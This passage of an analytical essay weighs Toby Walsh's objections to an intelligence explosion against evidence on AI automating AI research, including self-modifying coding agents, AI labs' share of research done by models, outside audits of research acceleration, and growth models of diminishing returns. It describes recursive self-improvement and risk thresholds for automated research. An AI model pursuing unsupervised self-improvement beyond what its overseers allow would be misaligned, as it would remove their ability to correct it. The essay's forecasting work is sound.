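Everitt and colleagues answer Walsh with a classification from Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Evolution shapes both the hardware and the software of bacteria. Humans inherit their hardware but can redesign their software, for instance by going to school. An artificial general intelligence would have designed hardware and software, which Everitt and colleagues think could allow it to develop unprecedentedly fast. This is a reason to expect artificial minds to improve faster than biological ones, but it applies to artificial minds at any level of intelligence, so it does not explain why the tipping point should be at the human level.

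Yampolskiy tries to justify the human level directly. He says some experts consider it special because of the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can do any calculation for which an "effective" method exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), such a method consists of a finite number of exact instructions and gives its result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle carry it out with paper and pencil, using "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity". Alan Turing also described a universal machine, which can imitate every other Turing machine by reading a description of it from its tape.

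Yampolskiy argues that a person with unlimited time and paper is equivalent to a universal Turing machine, and that such machines are very special. But universality is easy to achieve. Almost every modern computer is universal apart from its limited memory, and so are Bostrom's twenty poodles. If universality were the tipping point, computers would have passed it decades before Walsh wrote.

The larger problem is that a universal machine needs somebody to give it a program. If a program for a better mind exists, a patient person could in principle carry out its instructions by hand, but that wouldn't help them find the program, just as being able to type any novel doesn't enable a typist to compose a great one. Trying every possible program is hopeless, since there are about 10<sup>301</sup> that are only 1,000 bits long. The Church–Turing thesis is deliberately limited to procedures that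 require no insight or ingenuity, and designing a better mind probably requires both.

In his own 2015 paper, however, Yampolskiy suggests that even human ability may not be enough, because programmers carry their own "source code" in their DNA and still don't understand how it makes them intelligent. This doubt is not decisive either. As Chalmers told another critic, machine learning and artificial evolution may reach intelligence by a different route from ours, so people do not need to understand their own minds completely.

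Hall avoids the confusion by separating computational universality from the ability to improve oneself without limit. People might build a machine equal to themselves, and that machine might build another, with no improvement at any step. Hall suspects that the average individual falls just short of being able to improve without limit but that the scientific community can do it, since there seems to be no limit to what it can eventually learn. On this view, a takeoff would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. Hall puts that level at an IQ of about 140 but admits that IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate.

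### The threshold as a job

The best answer to Walsh extends Hall's idea by defining the threshold as the ability to do AI research. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, a 2011 essay by Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, contrasts a machine that could work as a general household servant with one that could work in an AI research laboratory. The servant might count as human-level, but it would not start an explosion, because the pace of AI research would still depend on how fast and how deeply people can think. The explosion would begin when a sufficiently qualified machine "turns up for work" at the laboratory.

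*From AGI to Superintelligence*, a Situational Awareness essay that predicts an intelligence explosion, uses the same test. The AI researchers it describes may be unable to walk around the office or make coffee, but they can do machine-learning research on a computer. A leading laboratory with a few hundred human researchers would then have the equivalent of more than 100,000 times as many.

This threshold gives humans no special status. It is set at human ability in one field, AI research, because humans do that research now. It also requires no general scale of intelligence, since a machine could meet it while being much worse than people at most other things. It removes part of the circularity too, because researchers already improve AI systems, and a machine that could do everything they do could also improve those systems.

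No one has yet shown that people can build such a machine. Hall expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but programming has turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs that AI does well. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded that what was needed to automate the engineering side of AI development already existed, but that AI would need further progress to be creative enough to replace human researchers.

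That division matters because the tasks still left to people can hold up the rest. If machines did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old pace, research would go at most ten times faster. If machines did 99%, it would go at most a hundred times faster. Progress could therefore speed up gradually for a long time, and the largest acceleration might come only when machines took over the last few tasks.

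Even a machine that can improve AI would not necessarily set off runaway improvement. Chalmers reports that a teacher at one of his talks parodied the argument for an intelligence explosion. If we could train a "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher, that person could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Teachers have trained teachers for centuries without any such result. Chalmers notes that we may be unable to train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. AI differs in that people can copy a good system many times and run it faster. Still, a process can feed back into itself without exploding, as teaching does, and whether AI improvement explodes depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

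### How long AI took to cross the human range

Bostrom's prediction of a brief period of rough equality between humans and machines can be compared with past progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measured how long machines took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans in chess (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020), Go (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020), English draughts (*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*) and ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image*, 2020).

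| Task | Beginner level | Best human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | Between about 1956 and 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| Classifying photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

In the three board games, machines took decades to improve from the level of the weakest human players to that of the strongest. This supports Walsh's remark that human ability covers a wide range and counts against the idea that machines always cross that range quickly. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* is a blog post by a writer who had found the argument for a quick crossing very convincing but changed position after seeing Grace's data.

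Photographs are the exception, though the human benchmarks are rough. Five beginners had a median error rate of 19%, and one expert, a trained annotator, had an error rate of 5.1%. The winning system in 2012 had an error rate of 15.3%, and a system from 2015 had one of 4.5%.

Chess ratings show no sign of a takeoff after programs passed the human level. On the Elo scale, where a beginner scores about 800 and the best human rating is 2882, programs rose from roughly 800 in 1957 (an uncertain figure) to 2902 in 2006, or about 43 points a year. By July 2020 the best program had reached 3558, a further gain of about 47 points a year.

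Walsh's opponents would not expect a tipping point in these data, because a chess program does not design chess programs. People did that work both before and after 2006, so the data cannot be used to test what happens when machines take over the research. They are relevant to how suddenly machines might become good enough to do so. If skill at AI research developed as chess did, machines would take decades to go from the level of a weak researcher to that of the best. If it developed as image classification did, they would take only a few years. The draughts record ends in 2007, when machines reached perfect play, and the other three end in 2020. None of the four records measures a general-purpose system.

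## Evidence from AI systems on self-improvement

In his meta-intelligence argument, Walsh argues that the idea of a singularity confuses the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at that task. For example, a chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to design a better chess program. In Chalmers's notation, an AI could have a high G (its own ability, for instance at programming) but a low G′ (the ability it can create in another system).

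### Walsh's evidence

Chalmers thought it likely that soon after machine learning produced AI, "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm" and so reach a system more intelligent than any human. Walsh questions this, arguing that progress in learning algorithms had been neither rapid nor easy, and that an algorithm's performance on a task often reached a ceiling that no amount of tweaking would raise.

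This objection is mostly about pace, and Chalmers had allowed for slow progress, since "soon" in his argument means within decades. He also wrote "we", so people may do the improving. People have kept improving AI systems since 2016. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017.

Walsh's main example is deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. By 2016 it had greatly improved speech recognition and computer vision, largely through bigger networks and more data. But a network that recognised speech better did not improve deep learning itself, because people made every improvement to the algorithms by thinking hard about them.

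In the excerpt from *2062* on Scroll.in, Walsh illustrates the point with Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu that learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people. He says it would take just as long to learn Mandarin again, and its skill had not fed back into the learning algorithm. The first-named author of the Deep Speech 2 paper was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, which has produced much of the recent evidence against Walsh's argument.

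Walsh also considers the Flynn effect in humans, named after the New Zealand researcher James Flynn. Raw scores on intelligence tests have risen since about 1930, by roughly three IQ points a decade in many countries, but the rise is easy to miss because test makers keep resetting the average to 100. Walsh considers the rise slow, and says that improving one's IQ is about as painful today as it was a century ago. In *2062* he adds that the usual explanations for the rise are nutrition, healthcare and access to school, and that learning a second language is as slow as ever for most people.

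People are a poor guide to machines on this point because engineers routinely edit neural networks, copy them and test the copies against one another, which nobody can do with a brain. Walsh's two accounts of people are also difficult to reconcile. In 2016 he wrote that we find it hard to learn how to learn better, but in *2062* he contrasts Deep Speech 2 with humans, who become better learners as they learn new tasks.

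### AI research as a task

Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligent system is by definition better than people in every domain. It would therefore be better at computer science and AI research, and could improve its successor up to whatever limits physics and theory impose. He concedes that nobody knows whether a system can improve intelligence in this way, which is why he ranks the objection so highly.

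His reply weakens Walsh's distinction. Improving AI systems is a task that people are paid to do, and a system that does it well has at least as much meta-intelligence as the researchers it replaces. Deep Speech 2 never improved deep learning because its task was transcribing Mandarin, so its failure is weak evidence about a system trained to write software and run experiments.

But the reply works by definition. It does not show that anyone can build a machine that is better than people at everything, or that such a machine would find large improvements. What it does is turn Walsh's argument into a question that evidence can answer, namely how much AI systems contribute to making better AI systems. That contribution comes in degrees:

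1. A system learns a task.
2. It learns new tasks faster because of the tasks it has already learned.
3. It improves one component of AI development, such as a piece of training code.
4. It does most AI research, while people set the goals and check the results.
5. It designs and builds its own successor with no people involved, and the successor can do the same.

Walsh's examples from 2016 and 2018 all belong on the bottom step. Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for different steps, which causes confusion. In the broad sense, it means any improvement that also makes a system better at making further improvements, which can happen in a small way from the third step up. Anthropic reserves the term for the fully autonomous loop on the top step.

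### Learning faster from earlier learning

Walsh was right about Deep Speech 2, but other systems were already using what they learned from one task to learn another. In 2018, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*. They trained a network to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles, then trained it further to classify texts such as film reviews. With 100 labelled examples, it did as well as a network trained from scratch on up to 100 times as many.

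Earlier learning now routinely helps large language models with new tasks, many of which they can pick up from an instruction and a few examples, without further training. This contradicts the general lesson that Walsh drew from Deep Speech 2, though not his narrower point about algorithms. Earlier training gave Howard and Ruder's network a better starting point, but people had still written the procedure by which it learned.

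### Systems that improve a component of AI

In automated architecture search, a program rather than a person designs the neural network. In November 2016, nine months after Walsh posted his paper, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google described a "controller" network that proposed designs for other networks. A computer trained each proposed network to classify small photographs, and the controller received that network's accuracy as a reward. After 12,800 designs, with 800 graphics processors running at once, the best network had an error rate of 3.65%, about as good as the best human-designed networks.

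The winning network could sort photographs but could not search for networks, so the controller could not use it to improve its own search. People had also chosen the building blocks the controller could combine. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that combining such building blocks at random did about as well as some of the leading search methods, which suggests that much of the success came from people's choice of building blocks.

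AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has produced improvements to the system it runs on. Gemini, Google's language model, proposes changes to a computer program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the best ones go into a database that Gemini draws on for its next proposals. AlphaEvolve sped up one of the basic calculations used in training Gemini by 23% on average, which cut the total training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres.

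Gemini thus helped to shorten its successors' training, but only by 1%, or one day in every 100. The developers described the gains as moderate and said each cycle of improvement took months. AlphaEvolve also works only on problems whose solutions can be tested automatically.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from May 2025, comes closer to what Walsh said did not exist. Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues started with a coding agent, which is a language model with a program that lets it read and edit files and run commands. The agent studies a record of its own failures, proposes a change to its own program and implements it. The new agent then attempts a set of coding problems. If it still works, it joins an archive. Later rounds pick their parents from this archive, including some that scored poorly but may lead to better agents.

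Over 80 rounds, the share of problems the agents solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test made of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a test covering several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to produce several solutions and choose among them. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent making the changes stayed the same, and that version made less progress. So agents that had become better at coding were also better at improving coding agents, a link that Walsh denies in his meta-intelligence argument.

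The effect was real but limited. The agents improved their tools and working habits, but the language model that does most of their reasoning stayed the same throughout. People had also fixed the benchmark and the selection rules, and a single run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

### Experiments by AI agents in 2026

Newer systems carry out larger parts of a research project. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, describes a test that the company repeats with every Claude model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends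 heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so nobody should expect a real training run to become 52 times faster.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open research problem of whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score runs from 0%, where the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor, to 100%, where it does as well as if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost roughly $18,000. They formed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

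People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents also had far more working hours than two people have in a week. The result still goes well beyond architecture search, because nobody gave the agents a list of possible answers.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, mention a system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops generally have lower standards for papers than the main conference does, and Chan and colleagues call the system an early proof of concept.

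### How much of the research AI does

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research and development (R&D) they have handed over to AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes tracking the share of AI R&D that AI performs. By the company's estimate, Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year. Chan and colleagues, who date the 1% to March, describe the measure as the share of work that AI completed autonomously with only high-level human supervision.

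Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the 26% figure. A Claude model may apply too loose a standard for what counts as leading a project, and the line between leading and assisting is not sharp. The rise is therefore more informative than the level, provided that the raters applied the same standard throughout. Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it is well short of most AI research.

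According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The count covers lines that the company can attribute to Claude, and some of the remaining code was also machine-generated. By September the share had passed 90%, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October.

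Writing code and leading research differ in who decides what to do. An Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* says, roughly, that humans have the ideas and models implement and test them about ten times faster than before. The company's engineering is close to the fourth step of the ladder, but its research is further from it.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can achieve, and employees have started building tools to monitor the agents.

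### How much faster research has become

A company can produce far more code without making much faster progress. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

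Such estimates have a poor record. METR, which evaluates AI models, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey cited in the report gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale, and compared the period since October 2025 with the nineteen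 months before it.

| Measure at Anthropic | Period | Compared with | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | Second quarter of 2026 | 2024 | 8 times |
| Research staff's own estimate of their output | March 2026 | Working without AI | 4 times |
| Growth of the benchmark index | Since October 2025 | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with models from all developers | Since October 2025 | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.4 times |

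METR judges overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower result for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

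Faster progress could also come from more staff or more computing power. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Suppose progress used to run at one unit a year and now runs at two, and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would run at 1.2 units a year, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. This roughly agrees with Anthropic's position in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

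Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR also disagrees with Anthropic in that it thinks the models of mid-July may already have crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for automated research.

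A fourfold gain in personal output can produce a less than twofold gain in progress because researchers who work faster still wait for experiments and share limited computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an Anthropic estimate that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one observed. The post calls that far too pessimistic and guesses that making researchers about five times faster would be enough.

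### Research judgement

Anthropic says AI systems mostly lack judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. *When AI builds itself* describes an attempt to measure this judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

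These moments favour the models because Anthropic chose ones where the researcher had made a mistake. In a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic therefore treats the results as a way to compare models over time, not to compare models with people. The real proportions of the two kinds of decision are unknown, but if a researcher's decisions were split evenly between them, a model with these scores would win about 42% of the time overall.

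TASTE, a test that Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, instead measures how often a model agrees with human experts about which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it. This kind of judgement has apparently not improved along with coding. With so few pairs, though, differences of several points may be noise, and the experts' preferences don't establish which project would have succeeded.

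Tests on whole pieces of work have given a similar result. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the research group tried six models, including the two that led its general index of AI capability, on real tasks from its own work in November 2026. None met the standard it expects of employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, a serious handicap for a system that is supposed to select its own improvements.

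The tests that show rapid progress mostly have a clear score, such as running time or the number of faults repaired. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic suggests that judgement could be another ability that AI lacks at first and later gains, as happened with explaining jokes. The company also argues that research depends less on rare insight than people suppose, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could do most of the work of improving AI before it had good judgement, though people would still have to set the direction.

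### Whether the singularity has begun

Some industry leaders think the process is already under way. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", and Elon Musk said in January 2026 that we had entered the singularity. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney disagree, arguing that today's systems do not improve themselves recursively. Bostrom takes a position between these two views.

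Altman's claim is milder than it sounds, because in the same essay he calls using AI to speed up AI research a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement and distinguishes it from a system that autonomously rewrites its own code. He could therefore accept much of what Riemer and Peter say about current systems. They differ over whether a process that still depends on human researchers should be called recursive self-improvement.

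Others doubt that anything unusual is happening. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who accuses the big AI companies of joining a "hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that AI would continue to progress, possibly faster, but he saw no game changer in Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic has an interest in appearing to be ahead, which is a reason to give more weight to METR's estimate than to counts of lines of code, though METR also estimates that there is a real acceleration.

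The singularity, as Walsh defines it, had not begun by December 2026. His definition requires runaway growth, but the best outside estimate was that the pace had doubled at one company, where staff still chose the direction. Anthropic says "we are not there yet" about the fully autonomous loop, and that it is not inevitable. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, write that the gains have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but think the newest systems are probably approaching it.

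Later evidence has weakened Walsh's factual premise more than his conclusion. He wrote in *2062* that nobody had built a computer system that could recursively improve itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine achieved recursive self-improvement in the broad sense in 2025, and AI systems now routinely help train their successors. Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find is a separate question, and Walsh's distinction between doing a task and getting better at it does not help answer it.

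## Growth models and data on diminishing returns

People who predict a singularity usually assume that each generation of machines will improve on the last by about the same fraction. Walsh thinks that in most AI research, progress has instead been easy at first and then very difficult. In his view, this helps explain why early AI researchers promised so much.

Walsh makes two separate claims about diminishing returns. The first is that improvements may shrink, so that a machine could improve itself endlessly and still gain only a limited amount. The second is that a machine may keep improving at a good pace while the problems it has to solve get harder even faster.

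### Gains that shrink

In Walsh's example, each generation improves by half as much as the one before, and he says that such a system will never do more than double its intelligence. This is true if intelligence starts at 1 and the first gain is 1/2, because the next levels are 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. But the limit depends on the size of the first gain, which Walsh does not give. In general, the limit is the starting level plus twice the first gain, so a system that starts at 1 and first gains 10 approaches 21.

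How fast the gains shrink matters even more. If the first gain is g and each later gain is a fraction q of the one before, the total gain approaches g/(1 − q). The table shows the limit for a system that starts at 1 with a first gain of 1/2.

| Each gain as a share of the last (q) | Limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 6 |
| 99% | 51 |
| 99.9% | 501 |
| 100% | none |

Returns diminish in every row but the last. Yet a limit of 501 times the starting level would allow intelligence to increase by orders of magnitude, as Walsh's definition of the singularity requires. His example shows that a limit is possible, but he does not estimate q, and nobody could measure it without an agreed scale for intelligence.

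Yampolskiy replies that diminishing returns need not produce a ceiling. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose terms shrink towards zero while their sum grows without limit. The sum keeps growing because the terms after 1/2 can be split into endlessly many groups that each add up to more than 1/2. The first group is 1/3 and 1/4, neither of which is smaller than 1/4. The second is the next four terms, none of which is smaller than 1/8, and the third is the eight after that.

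The grouping also shows how slowly the sum grows, since each group has twice as many terms as the one before. The sum passes 10 only after 12,367 terms, and 20 after about 272 million. If each term stood for a generation of machines and a generation took one day, intelligence would reach ten times its original level after 34 years and twenty times after about 746,000 years. Yampolskiy is right that shrinking gains do not imply a ceiling, but unbounded growth can be far too slow to count as a runaway.

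Shorter generations could change that. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves that gains of 1/n per cycle would take a system to infinity by a finite date if the cycles shortened fast enough. If cycle times halve, starting from one year, infinitely many cycles fit into two years. But the sixtieth cycle would have to take about 55 trillionths of a second, and the gains up to that point would still total less than 5. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, considers it highly unlikely that anyone could bring cycle times arbitrarily close to zero.

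Yampolskiy also suggests that as a system improves, its discoveries may have more effect on its intelligence, so returns might not diminish. He calls this "just as possible" as diminishing returns, but gives no evidence that the odds are equal.

### The complexity brake

Walsh takes the idea of rising difficulty, which he calls the "complexity brake" after Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, from their 2011 article in MIT Technology Review. Allen was a co-founder of Microsoft. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge, and their theories become more complicated. Allen and Greaves argued that this slows progress towards understanding cognition. Walsh adds that some people think theoretical physics is slowing in a similar way.

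Rising difficulty could stall even exponential improvement. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last, but each advance is three times as difficult as the one before. Relative to the problem it faces, each generation is two thirds as capable as its predecessor. After ten generations, the machines are 1,024 times as capable as at the start, but the next advance is 59,049 times as difficult as the first.

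Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that Allen had exaggerated the complexity of the brain. He argued that the genome holds far too little information to specify every connection separately, so the brain's design must rely heavily on repeated patterns. His reply concerns reverse-engineering the brain and doesn't settle whether other research problems get harder. The dispute about the brain also matters somewhat less now, because language models have improved enormously without a detailed theory of human cognition. Walsh's argument depends on how much more research each further advance in AI takes.

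### The proportionality thesis

Shrinking gains would contradict the proportionality thesis, Chalmers's assumption that the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion to intelligence. If a machine at level 1 can design one at level 1.5, then the machine at level 1.5 must be able to design one at level 2.25 or higher. In Walsh's halving example, it designs one at only 1.75, so the thesis already fails at this step.

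Chalmers defended the thesis only briefly. He wrote that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and that even among people, small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. His example was that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance.

Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when most of the easy discoveries were still available. An intelligence explosion requires the thesis to hold through many generations of machines, including late ones. Thorstad also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design intelligent systems. This point is close to Walsh's distinction between doing a task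 and improving one's ability to do it.

The thesis also covers only the size of each improvement. Even if every generation is 50% better than the last, progress slows if each one takes twice as long to design. A model that predicts whether progress speeds up has to include how much research each improvement requires and how many researchers are available to do it.

### Returns to research effort

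In economists' models of this kind, a quantity called the returns to research effort, or r, determines the result. It is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Software is twice as efficient if it gets the same performance from half the computing power. If r = 2, doubling cumulative research makes software four times as efficient. If r = 0.5, cumulative research must quadruple to make software twice as efficient.

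In the simplest model, AI systems do all the research, computing power stays fixed, and twice the efficiency means that the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then affects the next one in two ways:

1. The next doubling takes more research, by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup>, because the easier ideas have gone.
2. There are twice as many researchers to do it.

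The next doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> ÷ 2, or 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>, times as long as the one before.

| r | Research needed for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
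| 1.9 | 1.44 times | 0.72 times | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |

In every row, each doubling takes more research than the last, so ideas get harder to find, as Walsh says. But progress slows down only if r is below 1. At r = 1, the growth in the workforce exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and efficiency grows exponentially. Above 1, growth is hyperbolic. At r = 2, infinitely many doublings, including the first, would take about 3.4 years in total.

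Some limit would have to interrupt this acceleration. With r = 2 and a first doubling of one year, the twentieth doubling would take about twelve hours, while a large training run can take three months. Ord argues that models like this one are wrong to treat feedback as continuous. A new system has to exist before it can help build the next one, and if that always takes some minimum time, efficiency cannot reach infinity in a finite time.

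A system that improves in cycles can still grow extremely fast. If it starts at 2 and adds the square of its current level in every cycle, four cycles of equal length take it to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is faster than exponential growth, though it has no mathematical singularity. Ord's result therefore rules out reaching infinity in a finite time but still allows runaway growth.

Ord also notes that these models describe an explosion in efficiency, or in the amount of AI labour, rather than in intelligence. A thousandfold gain in efficiency allows a thousand times as many AI researchers, but they need not be any more intelligent. Ord treats this as a lower bound, since the same researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

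### What falling research productivity implies

Research gets harder in many fields. Thorstad reports that American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet the growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, and chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor numbers every two years, by spending far more on research.

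Thorstad infers that AI research will probably have diminishing returns too, and argues that AI systems doing the research would face the same problem, because it comes from the supply of discoveries rather than from the people looking for them. Machines may be better than people at keeping up with a large body of knowledge, but they too will find the easiest ideas first.

The chip figures imply a high value of r, although they look bad for an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that, when progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Moore's law produced about 21 doublings in those 43 years, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings, so r was about 5. This effort includes equipment as well as people, and Chan and colleagues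 note that r is lower when only labour increases. Still, research productivity can fall a long way while r stays well above 1.

Moore's law did not produce runaway growth, because people did most of the research on better chips, and the number of researchers did not double each time the number of transistors did. When people do the research, diminishing returns have usually been enough to prevent acceleration. The argument for an intelligence explosion is that full automation would remove the limit set by the number of human researchers, because every gain in efficiency would enlarge the research workforce.

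### Estimates of r for AI

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from empirical evidence that such feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three areas of AI and were less confident. They compared the number of published papers, as a proxy for research effort, with estimates of how quickly software had become more efficient, and calculated a range of plausible values for r. Chan and colleagues give the central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9.

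The estimates are highly uncertain. The 90% interval for language models, which had the highest central estimate, runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning both include values below 1, and one of them runs from 0.38 to 2.71. In the simplest model, a value of 0.38 means that each doubling takes about three times as long as the last, while a value of 2.71 means that it takes about two thirds as long.

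Counting papers is also a crude way to measure research. Language models use "residual connections", which drew heavily on work in computer vision, but a count of papers on language leaves that work out. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Computing power grew at a continuously compounded rate of 1.3 a year, and staff at 0.85. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, so research effort grew at about 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, which makes r roughly 0.96, just below the threshold. This measure leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate of r.

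Chan and colleagues list further reasons why the true value could differ:

- **It could be lower** because computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. Some apparent gains in software only work at large scale, and might not have appeared with a fixed stock of computers.
- **It could be higher** because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better ways of using tools.
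- **It could also be higher** if ability matters more than numbers. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

The model may fail under extreme conditions. Economists have tested it on growth of a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far faster. The model also has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so in the model an infinite workforce would produce infinite progress almost immediately. In practice, researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

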